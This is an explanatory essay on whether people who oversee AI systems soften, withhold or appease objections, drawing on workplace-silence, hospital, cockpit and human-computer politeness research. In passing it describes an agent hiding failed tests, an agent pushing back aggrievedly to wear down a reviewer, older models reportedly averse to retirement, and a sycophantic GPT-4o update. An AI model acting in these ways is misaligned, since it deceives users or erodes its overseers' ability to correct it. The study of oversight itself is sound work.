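# Self-censorship and appeasement by people who oversee powerful AI systems

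## What overseers do, and how they can hold back

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on people to check what it does. Some of these people score a chatbot's answers. Others approve or refuse the steps a program proposes to take on a computer, and a few decide whether to release a new system to the public. An overseer is a person whose job includes judging an AI system's work and who can object to it, correct it or stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence how it runs or what effects it has. The paper describes the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk. The European Union's AI Act has the same aim, and its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.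 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) observes that experts who used to do a task themselves increasingly check an AI system's attempt at it.

This kind of oversight depends on overseers reporting the problems they see. A person who spots a fault may phrase the objection so gently that nobody acts on it, drop it, or try to keep the system from reacting badly. Whether overseers do this with AI systems, why they would, and how much harm it does are open questions. Few researchers have studied professional overseers of today's strongest systems, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary users, students in laboratories, and workplaces where everyone involved is human.

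### Rating, approving, releasing

Developers train a chatbot partly by having it write answers to a prompt, scoring those answers, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, where the score depends partly on whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings. A rater who marks a poor answer "fairly good" out of kindness therefore affects the scores of many other answers, because the reward model learns from that rating.

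Some overseers approve the actions of agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run commands and send messages as well as answer questions. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check took over most of that work for individual subscribers and teams in August 2026, letting safe commands through and blocking risky ones. People still review the results, but they do so later. Engineers at the software company Adobe, for instance, receive finished code changes from agents that have run unattended. Anthropic still advises users to check the agent's actions themselves when the stakes for live systems are high.

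Some overseers decide whether a whole model can be released. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee of its board would have authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee still governs safety practices across OpenAI, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to it. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever used its power to delay releases, because the proceedings are confidential. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether its members have found nothing serious, objected and won, or kept a worry to themselves.

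Companies also decide when to retire a model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company regularly retires older models, and requests to them then fail. Some people now object on the models' behalf. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and that retiring them is disrespectful. Someone deciding whether to retire a model may therefore have expectations, right or wrong, about how it will react.

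### Notice, voice, heed

An overseer's objection changes something only after three stages: she notices a fault, she reports it to a person or system that can act on it, and that person or system heeds her. Holding back is a failure at the second stage, when she has noticed a problem but doesn't report it, or doesn't report it in full. An overseer with a stop button doesn't need to tell anyone, because pressing the button is both objection and remedy. She still holds back if she has a doubt and doesn't press it.

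Sterz and colleagues give a longer list of what oversight needs: knowledge of the situation, power to change the outcome, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the job. An overseer without knowledge won't notice problems, and one without power, such as someone whose stop button does not work, will object to no effect. Voicing depends mostly on the other two. For example, they suggest that an overseer who has to file a report every time she overrides the system, and who believes she has no good explanation to give, may let the output stand. They offer this as a possibility and have not measured it.

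Oversight often fails for reasons other than overseers holding back. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that people cannot meaningfully oversee in real time the code changes a language model makes in a complex system, because even the system's developers often do not understand what such changes will do. Being frank does not help a reviewer who cannot tell what a change will do. Manheim and Homewood also describe systems that include a person only to tick a box, with no provision for that person's judgement, so speaking up would achieve little.

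OpenAI's mistake in April 2025 was mostly a failure to heed its testers. Before the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some staff who tried it by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The formal tests looked good and the trial users liked the new version, so the company went ahead. The update turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days and described the launch as "the wrong call". The testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, so they had noticed it only in part, but nothing in the company's account suggests that they withheld a concern. It would probably have helped more for managers to give the testers' reports more weight than for the testers to be bolder.

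### Softening, pre-emption and appeasement

Suppose an AI agent has worked overnight on an online shop's payment software, and in the morning a reviewer has to decide whether to approve its change. The automated tests all pass. But the change makes the software retry failed payments, and she is fairly sure, though not certain, that a customer will be charged twice if the connection drops just after the bank takes the money. The agent's summary of its work is long, fluent and confident, and her team would like to release the change today.

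She might soften the objection by stating it more mildly than she privately holds it. For example, she thinks the change is unsafe to release but writes, "Nice work! Might be worth another look at the retries at some point." She can be polite without softening the objection if she still states all of it, as in "Thanks for this, but I'm blocking it because it may charge people twice."

Pre-emption means changing a decision to avoid an expected reaction, before anyone has pushed back. Someone reviewing an AI system's code might tell a colleague, "I'm only asking for a clearer error message, because if I question the retries it'll send me ten more pages."

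An overseer appeases when she gives way on a matter of substance to avoid displeasure, conflict or retaliation. Suppose she did object, and the agent sent back a reply that reads as aggrieved and defends every line. She still believes customers will pay twice, but she writes, "Fair enough, we'll keep your version, and sorry for the hold-up."

All three involve a gap between what the overseer thinks and what she puts forward. Accommodation has no such gap, because it is an openly reasoned decision to take a system's interests or likely reactions into account. A company that announces, "We will keep the old model running for another year, at this cost, because it may have an interest in continuing," may be mistaken, but it has given reasons that anyone can dispute.

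### Why people keep quiet

Organisational researchers have studied the second stage for decades, but with human bosses in place of the AI system. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines upward voice as voluntarily communicating suggestions, concerns, opinions or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. This definition needs adjusting for an overseer, because objecting is her job rather than voluntary, and the person or system she addresses may not rank above her. The test should be whether the addressee can do something about the problem, as it is for the organisational scholars Pinder and Harlos. Psych Safety's *Employee Silence* summarises their definition as counting an employee as silent even if she complains to family, or to colleagues who can change nothing. By this test, a reviewer who complains about the retries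 over lunch and then approves the change has been silent. If she tells the agent, and the agent can rewrite the code, she has used her voice.

*Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (Van Dyne, Ang and Botero, 2003) sorts silence by motive. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, as when a reviewer no longer expects her comments to matter because the agent will produce just as much code tonight whatever she writes. Defensive silence comes from fear of the consequences of speaking up. Prosocial silence protects another person or a relationship. The reviewer might, for example, stay quiet to protect the colleague who set up the agent and whose project is already late.

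Their scheme was theoretical, but Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, later tested a questionnaire on 8,222 people in 33 countries. It could distinguish these motives and a fourth, selfish one, such as keeping quiet to avoid extra work. It is less clear which motive is most common. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003), people most often mentioned a fear of being seen in a bad light and so damaging relationships they valued, an answer in which fear and attachment are hard to separate. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychology, cites some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. All these findings come from human hierarchies. A coding agent ordinarily cannot end someone's career as a manager can, so the same motives may not carry over in the same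 proportions.

Van Dyne and colleagues propose that observers misjudge the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech, because silence gives them so little evidence. An overseer's click on "approve" reveals hardly more about the overseer's motives than silence does.

### One approval, several explanations

Suppose the reviewer approves the change and the shop charges some customers twice. Her manager wants to know what went wrong.

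Perhaps she believed the code was faulty but let it go because she was afraid that the agent would prove her wrong in writing, or that her manager would decide she was the one slowing everybody down. Or perhaps she was being tactful and wrote the mild note about the retries, which nobody read as a reason to stop. In both cases she noticed the fault but did not fully report it.

If she barely looks at the change because the agent has been right for months, she fails at the first stage. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking because one trusts it. If she instead looks closely, forms a doubt, and then reads and believes the agent's explanation that the bank ignores duplicate charges, she is deferring honestly. She has withheld nothing, even if the explanation later proves false. A rough way to tell deference from appeasement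 is to imagine a friend with no stake in the matter asking her that evening what she really thought of the change. If her answer would match her review, she did not hold back.

An overseer who lets something through on her fortieth review of the day may simply be tired. Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. Habit or weariness explains that decline more easily than a growing fear of the agent would. However, the experiment recorded only clicks, so it cannot distinguish testers who never read the command from those who had qualms but approved it anyway. The testers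 also had none of their own code at risk.

Figures from ordinary users of the same product support the same conclusion. These users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. They do not seem reluctant to contradict the agent, although rejecting a plan takes little effort, and they may often do so because they have changed their minds about what they wanted.

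People disagree about which of these explanations usually applies to overseers of powerful systems, and there are five main views. The first is that overseers will fall silent before powerful AI much as people do before powerful people. The second is that people speak more freely to a machine than to a person because they have less to fear from its opinion of them. The third is that oversight mostly fails earlier, through trust and inattention, so overseers seldom form an objection that they might then suppress out of tact. The fourth is that overseers do hold back, but in deference to the managers who bought the system, the colleagues who built it, or the company that wants it released. The fifth is that taking an AI system's reactions into account can be right, so some of what looks like appeasement may be good judgement.

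## The view that overseers will fall silent before powerful AI, as people do before powerful people

Junior doctors, co-pilots and office workers sometimes see a senior colleague making a mistake and keep it to themselves. People who hold this view expect overseers to behave in the same way towards a capable enough AI system. The argument has three steps:

1. People withhold objections when speaking up seems costly or futile.
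2. A capable AI system can make speaking up seem both, because it knows more than the overseer, is hard to replace and answers back.
3. So the overseers of such a system will withhold objections.

Researchers have studied the first step for about sixty years. Nearly all their evidence comes from human hierarchies, and most of it from hospitals. This evidence applies to AI only to the extent that an overseer's position resembles that of a nurse or a co-pilot, which the second step needs to establish.

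### Danger and futility

Organisational silence is the widespread withholding of concerns by people in an organisation. *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short version of their 2000 article, attributes it to a shared belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Managers feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, so they seldom ask for it and react badly when they get it. Employees swap stories about this and come to the same conclusion. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

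The shared belief can be wrong. If someone criticises a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the criticism, even if the two were unrelated. A team that reviews an AI agent's work could make the same mistake. If one reviewer spends an afternoon losing an argument with the agent and tells the others, they may all stop querying its code, even though it would have accepted most of their corrections. Morrison and Milliken offer a theory and don't measure how often beliefs spread this way.

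Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, recruited through part-time MBA classes, for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. When asked why, twelve said they feared a label such as "troublemaker". Eleven feared damaging a relationship, often with someone they relied on for information or help with their work. Ten thought that speaking would change nothing, nine feared a punishment such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to upset or harm somebody else. People could give several reasons, and the order means little because each count differs from the next by only one person. Most of these reasons do not depend on the boss punishing anyone, so they could also apply to people who oversee an AI that cannot punish them.

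Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, they describe this kind of silence as "a sense of inappropriateness". An overseer with such beliefs could truthfully deny being afraid of an AI system and still hold back. However, the beliefs concern people in authority, and an overseer may not think of an AI system in those terms.

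### Nurses, co-pilots and junior doctors

An authority gradient is a difference in standing between two people that makes the lower one hesitate to challenge the higher. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1966 by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues, a caller claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 nurses on hospital wards. He told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules also forbade nurses to take such an order by telephone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse, which suggests that people are poor at predicting whether they will stand up to a doctor.

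The experiment is weaker evidence of silence than it may seem. About half of the nurses who complied said they had not noticed the problem with the dose, so they had no objection to withhold. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, but with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult their colleagues, and only 2 of 18 went along with the order.

Accident investigators have found a similar problem in cockpits. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors played a part. In 31 of them, someone in the cockpit failed to catch or challenge another crew member's error. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. One would expect this if first officers hesitate to correct captains. But the 31 accidents include some in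 which a crew member missed the error and others in which they saw it and said too little. The review also leaves out flights on which a first officer spoke up and prevented an accident.

Simulations can more clearly separate noticing a problem from speaking up about it, because researchers can watch what people do. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) put 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics in a room with an actor playing a senior doctor. The doctor kept trying to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. He dismissed suggestions and told the students that he was ultimately responsible for what happened. According to the researchers, every student realised that the patient was in danger. Thirty-eight challenged the doctor directly and 21 never did.

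The 21 students who did not challenge the doctor still spoke. On average, they read the oxygen level aloud five times, compared with three times for the students who challenged him, and they made slightly more suggestions. One gave a softened warning that did nothing to help the patient, telling the doctor that the oxygen was at 74%, a dangerous level, and adding, "I think that's a little low."

The researchers also expected students to challenge less when an actor playing the patient's distraught sister was in the room, because she would distract them. But among the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when she was there, and only 6 of 20 did when she wasn't. Perhaps people find it harder to keep quiet in front of someone who will suffer for it. If so, an overseer reading code at a desk would find it easier to keep quiet, because she can't see the customers she is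 supposed to protect.

Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, interviewed eight residents (doctors in specialist training) after a simulated birth in which a supervisor wrongly refused an urgent caesarean. Some only reported the baby's heart tracing and felt that their duty ended there. Others presented the facts in a way meant to steer the supervisor towards the right decision without openly disagreeing, and some pressed for the operation. Residents who gave way told themselves that the supervisor was now responsible, or that the delay would probably have done no harm. One wondered whether they were "actually wrong", since they were still learning.

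In these simulations, a fellow resident whom the residents knew played the supervisor. They still felt the hierarchy, so the role seems to have mattered even without a real supervisor's power behind it. Eight interviews can show how people talk themselves out of an objection, but not how common this is.

### Many people do speak

Most health workers say they would object to most errors. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer-care staff in Switzerland four short descriptions of a colleague breaking a rule or making an error. Each description came in eight versions, which varied details such as the colleague's seniority and whether a patient was present. Across all versions, staff said they would probably speak up in 81% of their answers. The figure ranged from 45% for a version in which a colleague forgot to disinfect their hands to 96% for one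 in which a supervisor failed to check a prescription.

Seniority mattered in only some of these cases. Staff said they would be less willing to correct a senior doctor who broke a safety rule during a lumbar puncture, but a nurse's seniority did not affect their willingness to correct her when she prepared medication. All of these answers are predictions, and Hofling's results are a reason to discount them somewhat.

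*Conflict in intensive care units* (Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that 71% of trainee doctors were willing to raise a safety threat with a senior physician, but only 20% were willing to raise unprofessional behaviour. The review concludes that silence is not a default and depends on the context and the type of threat.

The two figures come from *Speaking up about traditional and professionalism-related patient safety threats* (Martinez, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a survey of interns and residents at six American medical centres. They cover only the 251 trainees who saw a high potential for harm to the patient, so the gap can't be explained by trainees thinking that bad behaviour is harmless. Across the whole survey, 58% named fear of conflict as a barrier to speaking up about unprofessional behaviour, compared with 42% for ordinary safety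 threats. Telling a senior doctor that he behaves badly is a more personal criticism than telling him that a dose is wrong.

An overseer's objections may divide in a similar way. "This code charges people twice" is a complaint about a piece of work, while "This agent hid a failed test from me" is closer to an accusation. If the hospital pattern carries over, overseers will report ordinary bugs fairly freely and hold back more about deception or recklessness, where silence could do more damage. This guess could easily be wrong, since an overseer may not feel awkward about accusing a program.

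In surveys about past behavior, the same person often reports speaking up on one occasion and staying silent on another. Niederhauser and Schwappach (2022), in *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, asked 471 staff at five Swiss clinics about the previous four weeks. In that time, 83% had spoken up at least once, and 41% had withheld a specific safety concern at least once. Senior and junior staff reported silence about equally often, which surprised the researchers. However, only 32% of those invited replied, and people who feel intimidated at work may be less likely to answer.

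Trainees in other countries give similar accounts. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* covers 771 trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain. Of these, 69% had prevented a colleague's error in the previous month, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation. In *Saudi radiology trainees’ insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace*, 58% of trainees disagreed that it was difficult to voice safety concerns.

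*Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a release from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports a survey of more than 3,500 American clinicians and administrators. Only 32% said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005. A company that sells communication courses co-sponsored both the 2005 and 2026 surveys. Much of the gap between this 32% and the Swiss 83% probably comes from the questions, since the Swiss staff only had to have spoken up at least once in a month.

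Some apparent timidity is also deliberate. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) ran 13 simulations of an obstetric emergency with 39 staff, in which an obstetrician made five scripted errors. Hardly anyone challenged the errors outright. Instead, colleagues asked innocent-sounding questions or said they felt uncomfortable. In interviews, participants described other methods, such as stating how long the baby's heart rate had been low or silently preparing equipment for an operation. Their main reason was that the patient could hear them, and they did not want her to lose trust in the team.

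The obstetricians said afterwards that they preferred these hints to open challenges. But many did not recognize the hints as challenges until the group discussed the simulation. An indirect challenge is sensible if the listener recognizes it as one, and a tired or overloaded listener may not.

An overseer has less reason to be indirect than someone speaking in front of a patient. In a code review, she can usually write "this is unsafe, don't release it" without frightening anyone. If she writes "are we happy with the retries?" instead, the agent may answer politely and change nothing.

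### Rank, expertise and dependence

The obvious objection to the second step is that an overseer is senior to the AI system. She can refuse its work, and it does not appraise her, set her pay or decide whether she keeps her job. If hospital research is a guide, that should make her more outspoken. According to the American Medical Association, about nine in ten of the trainees in Martinez and colleagues' survey would have pointed out a safety problem to a nurse, an intern or another resident, but only about six in ten would have told a senior physician. Overseers who think of a coding agent as a fast but careless junior should speak up at a rate closer to nine in ten.

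Several of the reasons for silence that people gave Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin also fit an AI system badly. It ordinarily can't punish an overseer. If she gets a reputation as a troublemaker, it will come from her colleagues and managers, so keeping silent to avoid it would be deference to them. She might not want to upset the system, since people are somewhat polite to computers, but this is probably weaker than the wish to protect a colleague. The remaining reasons, futility and dependence, together give the view its best support.

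Its defenders can reply that formal rank is only one source of power. In 1959, the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven listed expertise as a basis of power separate from the ability to reward or punish. In 1962, the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which increases with how much B wants what A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. So the only engineer who understands a payroll system can have power over a manager who could dismiss him.

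Senior people sometimes hold back from criticising their juniors. Jabaley and colleagues describe research on supervisors who avoid recording honest negative evaluations of weak trainees because they expect appeals and repercussions. An overseer is probably more like these supervisors than like a first officer who stays silent before a captain, because the supervisors' job is also to judge. Bank examiners and paid auditors can face similar pressure. But a trainee can appeal to people who have power over the supervisor, which an AI system ordinarily can't do.

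Expertise can silence an overseer by making her unsure of herself. In Schwappach and Gehring's study, staff with management duties were more likely to say that they would speak up, but this difference disappeared after accounting for other factors, including how uncomfortable people felt and how hard they found it to decide what to do. An extra point on a seven-point scale of difficulty was associated with a drop of about 0.30 points in the likelihood of speaking up, compared with 0.15 for an extra point of discomfort. These are correlations between questionnaire answers, but they suggest that senior rank may do little to help an overseer speak up when she can't tell whether the system is wrong.

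An overseer may stay silent because she doubts her own judgment, and sometimes she will be right to. As AI systems come to know more, this honest deference should account for more of her silences. The view holds only if there are also cases in which she still thinks the system is wrong but lets it pass because she expects to lose the argument. The two kinds of silence look the same from the outside, so a falling rate of objections to better systems would not by itself show that overseers had become timid.

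Emerson's formula oversimplifies dependence, because people usually fear losing something that the other party can take away. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, a research engineer kept quiet because a partner in the firm who gave him access to a lot of information might stop doing so. But a coding agent usually keeps working however harsh the last review was, so an overseer who relies on it all day has little to fear from offending it.

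However, the reviewer at the online shop may have something to lose by reporting a problem. Suppose she finds that the agent sometimes hides failed tests. If she reports this in full, her company may switch the agent off, and her team will have to do its overnight work by hand. The harder the agent is to replace, the more she has to lose, so she could want to keep quiet even though the agent has never objected to anything. This seems a better reason to expect silence than the idea that overseers will be in awe of a superior mind, and it applies even to fairly ordinary systems if people rely on them heavily. A company can weaken the effect by keeping a second system ready, or enough staff who can still do the work.

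Whether an AI discourages overseers by arguing back depends on what they can do. In Niederhauser and Schwappach's survey, the barrier staff chose most often was ineffectiveness (38%), while 25% chose the unpredictable reaction of the person concerned. An agent that meets every comment with a long and plausible defence could make objecting feel just as pointless. But a coding agent will usually make a change when its user insists, unlike the doctor in Violato and colleagues' simulation, who ignored his students. A reviewer who can block a release does not have to persuade the agent. Ordinary users of Claude Code often reject its plans, so they at least do not seem to find objecting futile.

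Futility is a more serious problem for overseers who can only advise. A rater whose score is one of many thousands may reasonably doubt that an honest low mark will change anything. So may a tester whose managers have overruled her last three warnings. In Schwappach and Gehring's study, staff were less willing to speak up to a nurse who skipped a medication double check if colleagues had already discussed the same lapse with her to no effect. The tester would stay silent for the same reason, but she would have learned from her managers that speaking up was useless, and the AI system's power would have little to do with it.

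The second step is therefore weak for a reviewer who can check the work herself, block it and quickly switch to another system. It is much more plausible for someone who can't check the work, has no veto and would lose a tool her team relies on. Employers could also remove the main difference between an AI system and a boss by letting the system allocate its overseer's shifts or draft her performance review. She would then have the same reasons for caution as the employees whom Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed.

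## The view that people speak more freely to machines than to people

Nurses and co-pilots hold back in front of other people, but some expect people to criticise a machine more readily than a colleague, because it has no feelings to hurt and its opinion of them does not matter. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people hold back with machines too. People rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. Those who expect people to speak more freely to machines think this finding was mistaken or is now out of date.

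If this view is right, tact should interfere less with overseeing AI than with overseeing people. Its proponents draw most of their evidence from experiments on students and the conversations of ordinary chatbot users, and none from professional overseers.

### Rating a computer to its face

When asked how a lesson went, a student usually gives the teacher a kinder answer than they would give a third party. Nass's team wanted to know whether people would show a computer the same kindness.

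In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) describes their procedure, which she later repeated. Each student sat at a desktop computer and read 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The students believed the computer was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer told everyone they had answered eight correctly. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well", which made it obvious what a polite person would say.

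Finally, the students rated the session on 21 adjectives, including "competent", "fair" and "warm". Ten did so on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten with pencil and paper. The mean rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Answers also varied less on the same computer. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, because they expected honest opinions to differ more.

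This experiment is unusually relevant to oversight because it measured how much students softened their judgements, and developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings. A user who rates an answer inside the chat is roughly like the students who stayed at the same computer, while a rater who fills in a separate form is more like those who went to the other room.

Nass and his colleagues explained such results with a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. According to the theory, people apply social rules to computers automatically, even though they know a computer is not a person. Byron Reeves and Nass argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially, so people react to social cues such as praise before they consider where the cues come from. This reaction differs from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics.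 They also claimed that everyone reacts this way and that experience does not remove the reaction. If so, an engineer who knows exactly how a coding agent works would still be lenient with it. Researchers still rely on the theory. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "a useful theoretical anchor" for thinking about politeness and language models.

Heyselaar ran what she describes as the first direct replication, with 132 participants recruited through a Dutch university. The mean rating was 5.7 both in the group that answered on the same computer and in the group that answered on the other one. Answers also varied by about the same amount in each group.

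Her result deserves more weight than that of the original experiment, which had only ten people in each group. Experiments that small often exaggerate an effect when they find one. With her sample, she would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one Nass reported. She could have missed a slight one, because her figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

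Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite in both rooms. People now tend to assume that computers share information, so those who moved next door may have thought that the first computer would receive their ratings. Both groups rated the tutor about as generously as the polite group had in the 1990s, which fits this explanation. But perhaps Dutch students in 2022 liked the tutor more than Stanford students had three decades earlier.

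A study with a robot did not find the effect either. In *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 people talk briefly with a robot and then rate it. Some gave their ratings to the same robot, some to a different robot, and some to a tablet computer. The researchers expected people to give kinder ratings when the robot they were rating collected them, but the data did not support this. They warn that small samples, including their own, make findings in this field unreliable.

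### When only the label changes

Other researchers have kept the machine's behaviour constant and changed only what people believed about it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, put 40 students through a mock job interview over loudspeakers. Every student heard the same recorded and distorted voice, but half believed the speaker was a person and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. All expected the interviewer to decide whether they got the job.

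A hidden camera showed that students smiled during about 13% of their answers to the supposed person and 8% of their answers to the supposed computer. They filled silences during 47% of answers to the person and 28% of answers to the computer. Aharoni and Fridlund interpret this as a greater effort to engage or appease the human interviewer. The two groups described the interviewer in much the same way on questionnaires, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

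This experiment is a useful test because the interviewer had some power over the students, even if the job was imaginary. An AI system that drafted its overseer's performance review would have similar power over her, and the results suggest that she would defer to it less than to a human boss. But smiling takes little effort, and the students had no objection to withhold. They might have behaved differently if a real job had depended on the computer's assessment.

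In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) asked 130 students to rank items, such as a mirror and a flashlight, by how much they would help someone stranded in a desert. The students then discussed their rankings by text with a partner who disagreed with them. All the replies were scripted, but some students believed they came from a program and others believed they came from a student next door. The researchers counted remarks that had more to do with the relationship than the task, such as compliments, attempts to persuade and concessions. Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to the supposed person and 2.8 to the supposed program.

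The students gave way to the program less often than to the supposed person, as this view predicts. But they also tried to influence it less often, and their comments to it averaged 28 words, compared with 35 to the supposed person. So with less need for tact, they mostly put less into the conversation rather than arguing harder.

An overseer with the same attitude might reject an agent's change without embarrassment and then say too little about what is wrong with it. That would be a smaller problem than approving the change, but it would leave the agent, or the colleague who has to repair the code, with little to work with.

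### Blunt requests and blunt objections

Ordinary users of AI are often curt. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the tone of 250,000 conversations and finds that 81.5% were blunt, meaning that the user gave terse commands with no softening language. Another 11.6% were neutral, 5.6% were polite, and only 0.4% were deferential, meaning that the user apologised or hedged so much that they played down their own authority. If powerful AI already intimidated most of its users, one would expect more of them to be deferential.

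However, these figures describe how people address an AI system in general, and most of their messages are probably requests. Someone can be brusque when asking for a table and still hesitate to say that the numbers in it look wrong. The figures also lack a comparison with how people write to each other, and many people send terse messages to colleagues too.

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) reports an experiment that compared how the politeness of 1,684 participants changed over conversations with AI and with other people. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), politeness faded faster with AI, though a human-like avatar slowed the decline. An overseer who has reviewed an agent's work every day for a year should therefore be much less polite to it than in their first conversation.

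*Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found a less consistent pattern in real chatbot conversations. Users became more likely to say thank you up to about the fourth turn, and their use of "please" rose steeply before falling. Some of the thanks may only mark the end of a conversation, because users typically thanked the chatbot in their last message. Even so, users did not start out polite and become steadily ruder.

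How people disagree with machines is more relevant, but there is less research on it. *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier findings on politeness to robots as contradictory. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites other work by Lumer and Hendrik Buschmeier as showing that people reserve softening language for human partners and are more direct and authoritative with AI.

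With machines, people may also replace one sort of politeness with another. Coelho et al. (2026) had German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. They gave the robot more direct commands but also used more stock polite forms with it, such as "could you pass me that?" With a human partner, they asked for information more often and softened what they said in subtler ways. The stock forms need little thought and don't hide what the speaker wants, so they should do little harm in a review.

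A reviewer can be rude and still leave out the most serious part of her objection, so counting polite words gives only weak evidence of whether people are frank. Nass's ratings are a better measure because they show whether people changed their judgement as well as their tone.

Some evidence also suggests that people feel less pressure when a machine criticises them. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, built an automated co-host for video meetings that reminded people to let others speak. They tested it in a study of 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which had the co-host. In interviews, hosts and people who had talked too much explained away its criticism. The researchers conclude that AI systems "exert little normative pressure", meaning that people feel little need to conform to them. They also mention an experiment in which adults changed their answers to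 match those of other people but not those of humanoid robots.

An overseer who raises an objection should therefore find it easier to shrug off apparent disapproval from an agent than from a colleague. But the co-host was a simple program that followed fixed rules, and its users had no reason to think that it understood the meeting better than they did. People may find it harder to dismiss criticism from a system that has often been right when they were wrong. Dismissing it would also sometimes be a mistake, because the criticism would be correct.

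### Anger without much outrage

People are also willing to punish machines. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports on experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up some of their own money to punish algorithms that had treated them unfairly. They became about as angry with an algorithm as with a person and retaliated just as often. The experiments come from *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026), which examined whether punishing a machine is as satisfying as punishing a person. One study found it less satisfying, but later studies only partly replicated this result.

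According to Dolan, participants felt more strongly that justice had been done if the machine responded to the punishment, for instance by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers. They seem to have wanted the machine to understand that it had been unfair. This suggests that people could find it more rewarding to criticise an AI system that reacts, although a plea made before the overseer decides might have a different effect.

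Participants in the experiments retaliated against machines as often as against people. This is good evidence against the idea that people are generally timid with machines, but it doesn't show that they are bolder with machines than with each other. The participants had also been treated unfairly themselves, whereas the reviewer at the online shop has not lost any money and is unlikely to be angry about a bug that will charge strangers twice.

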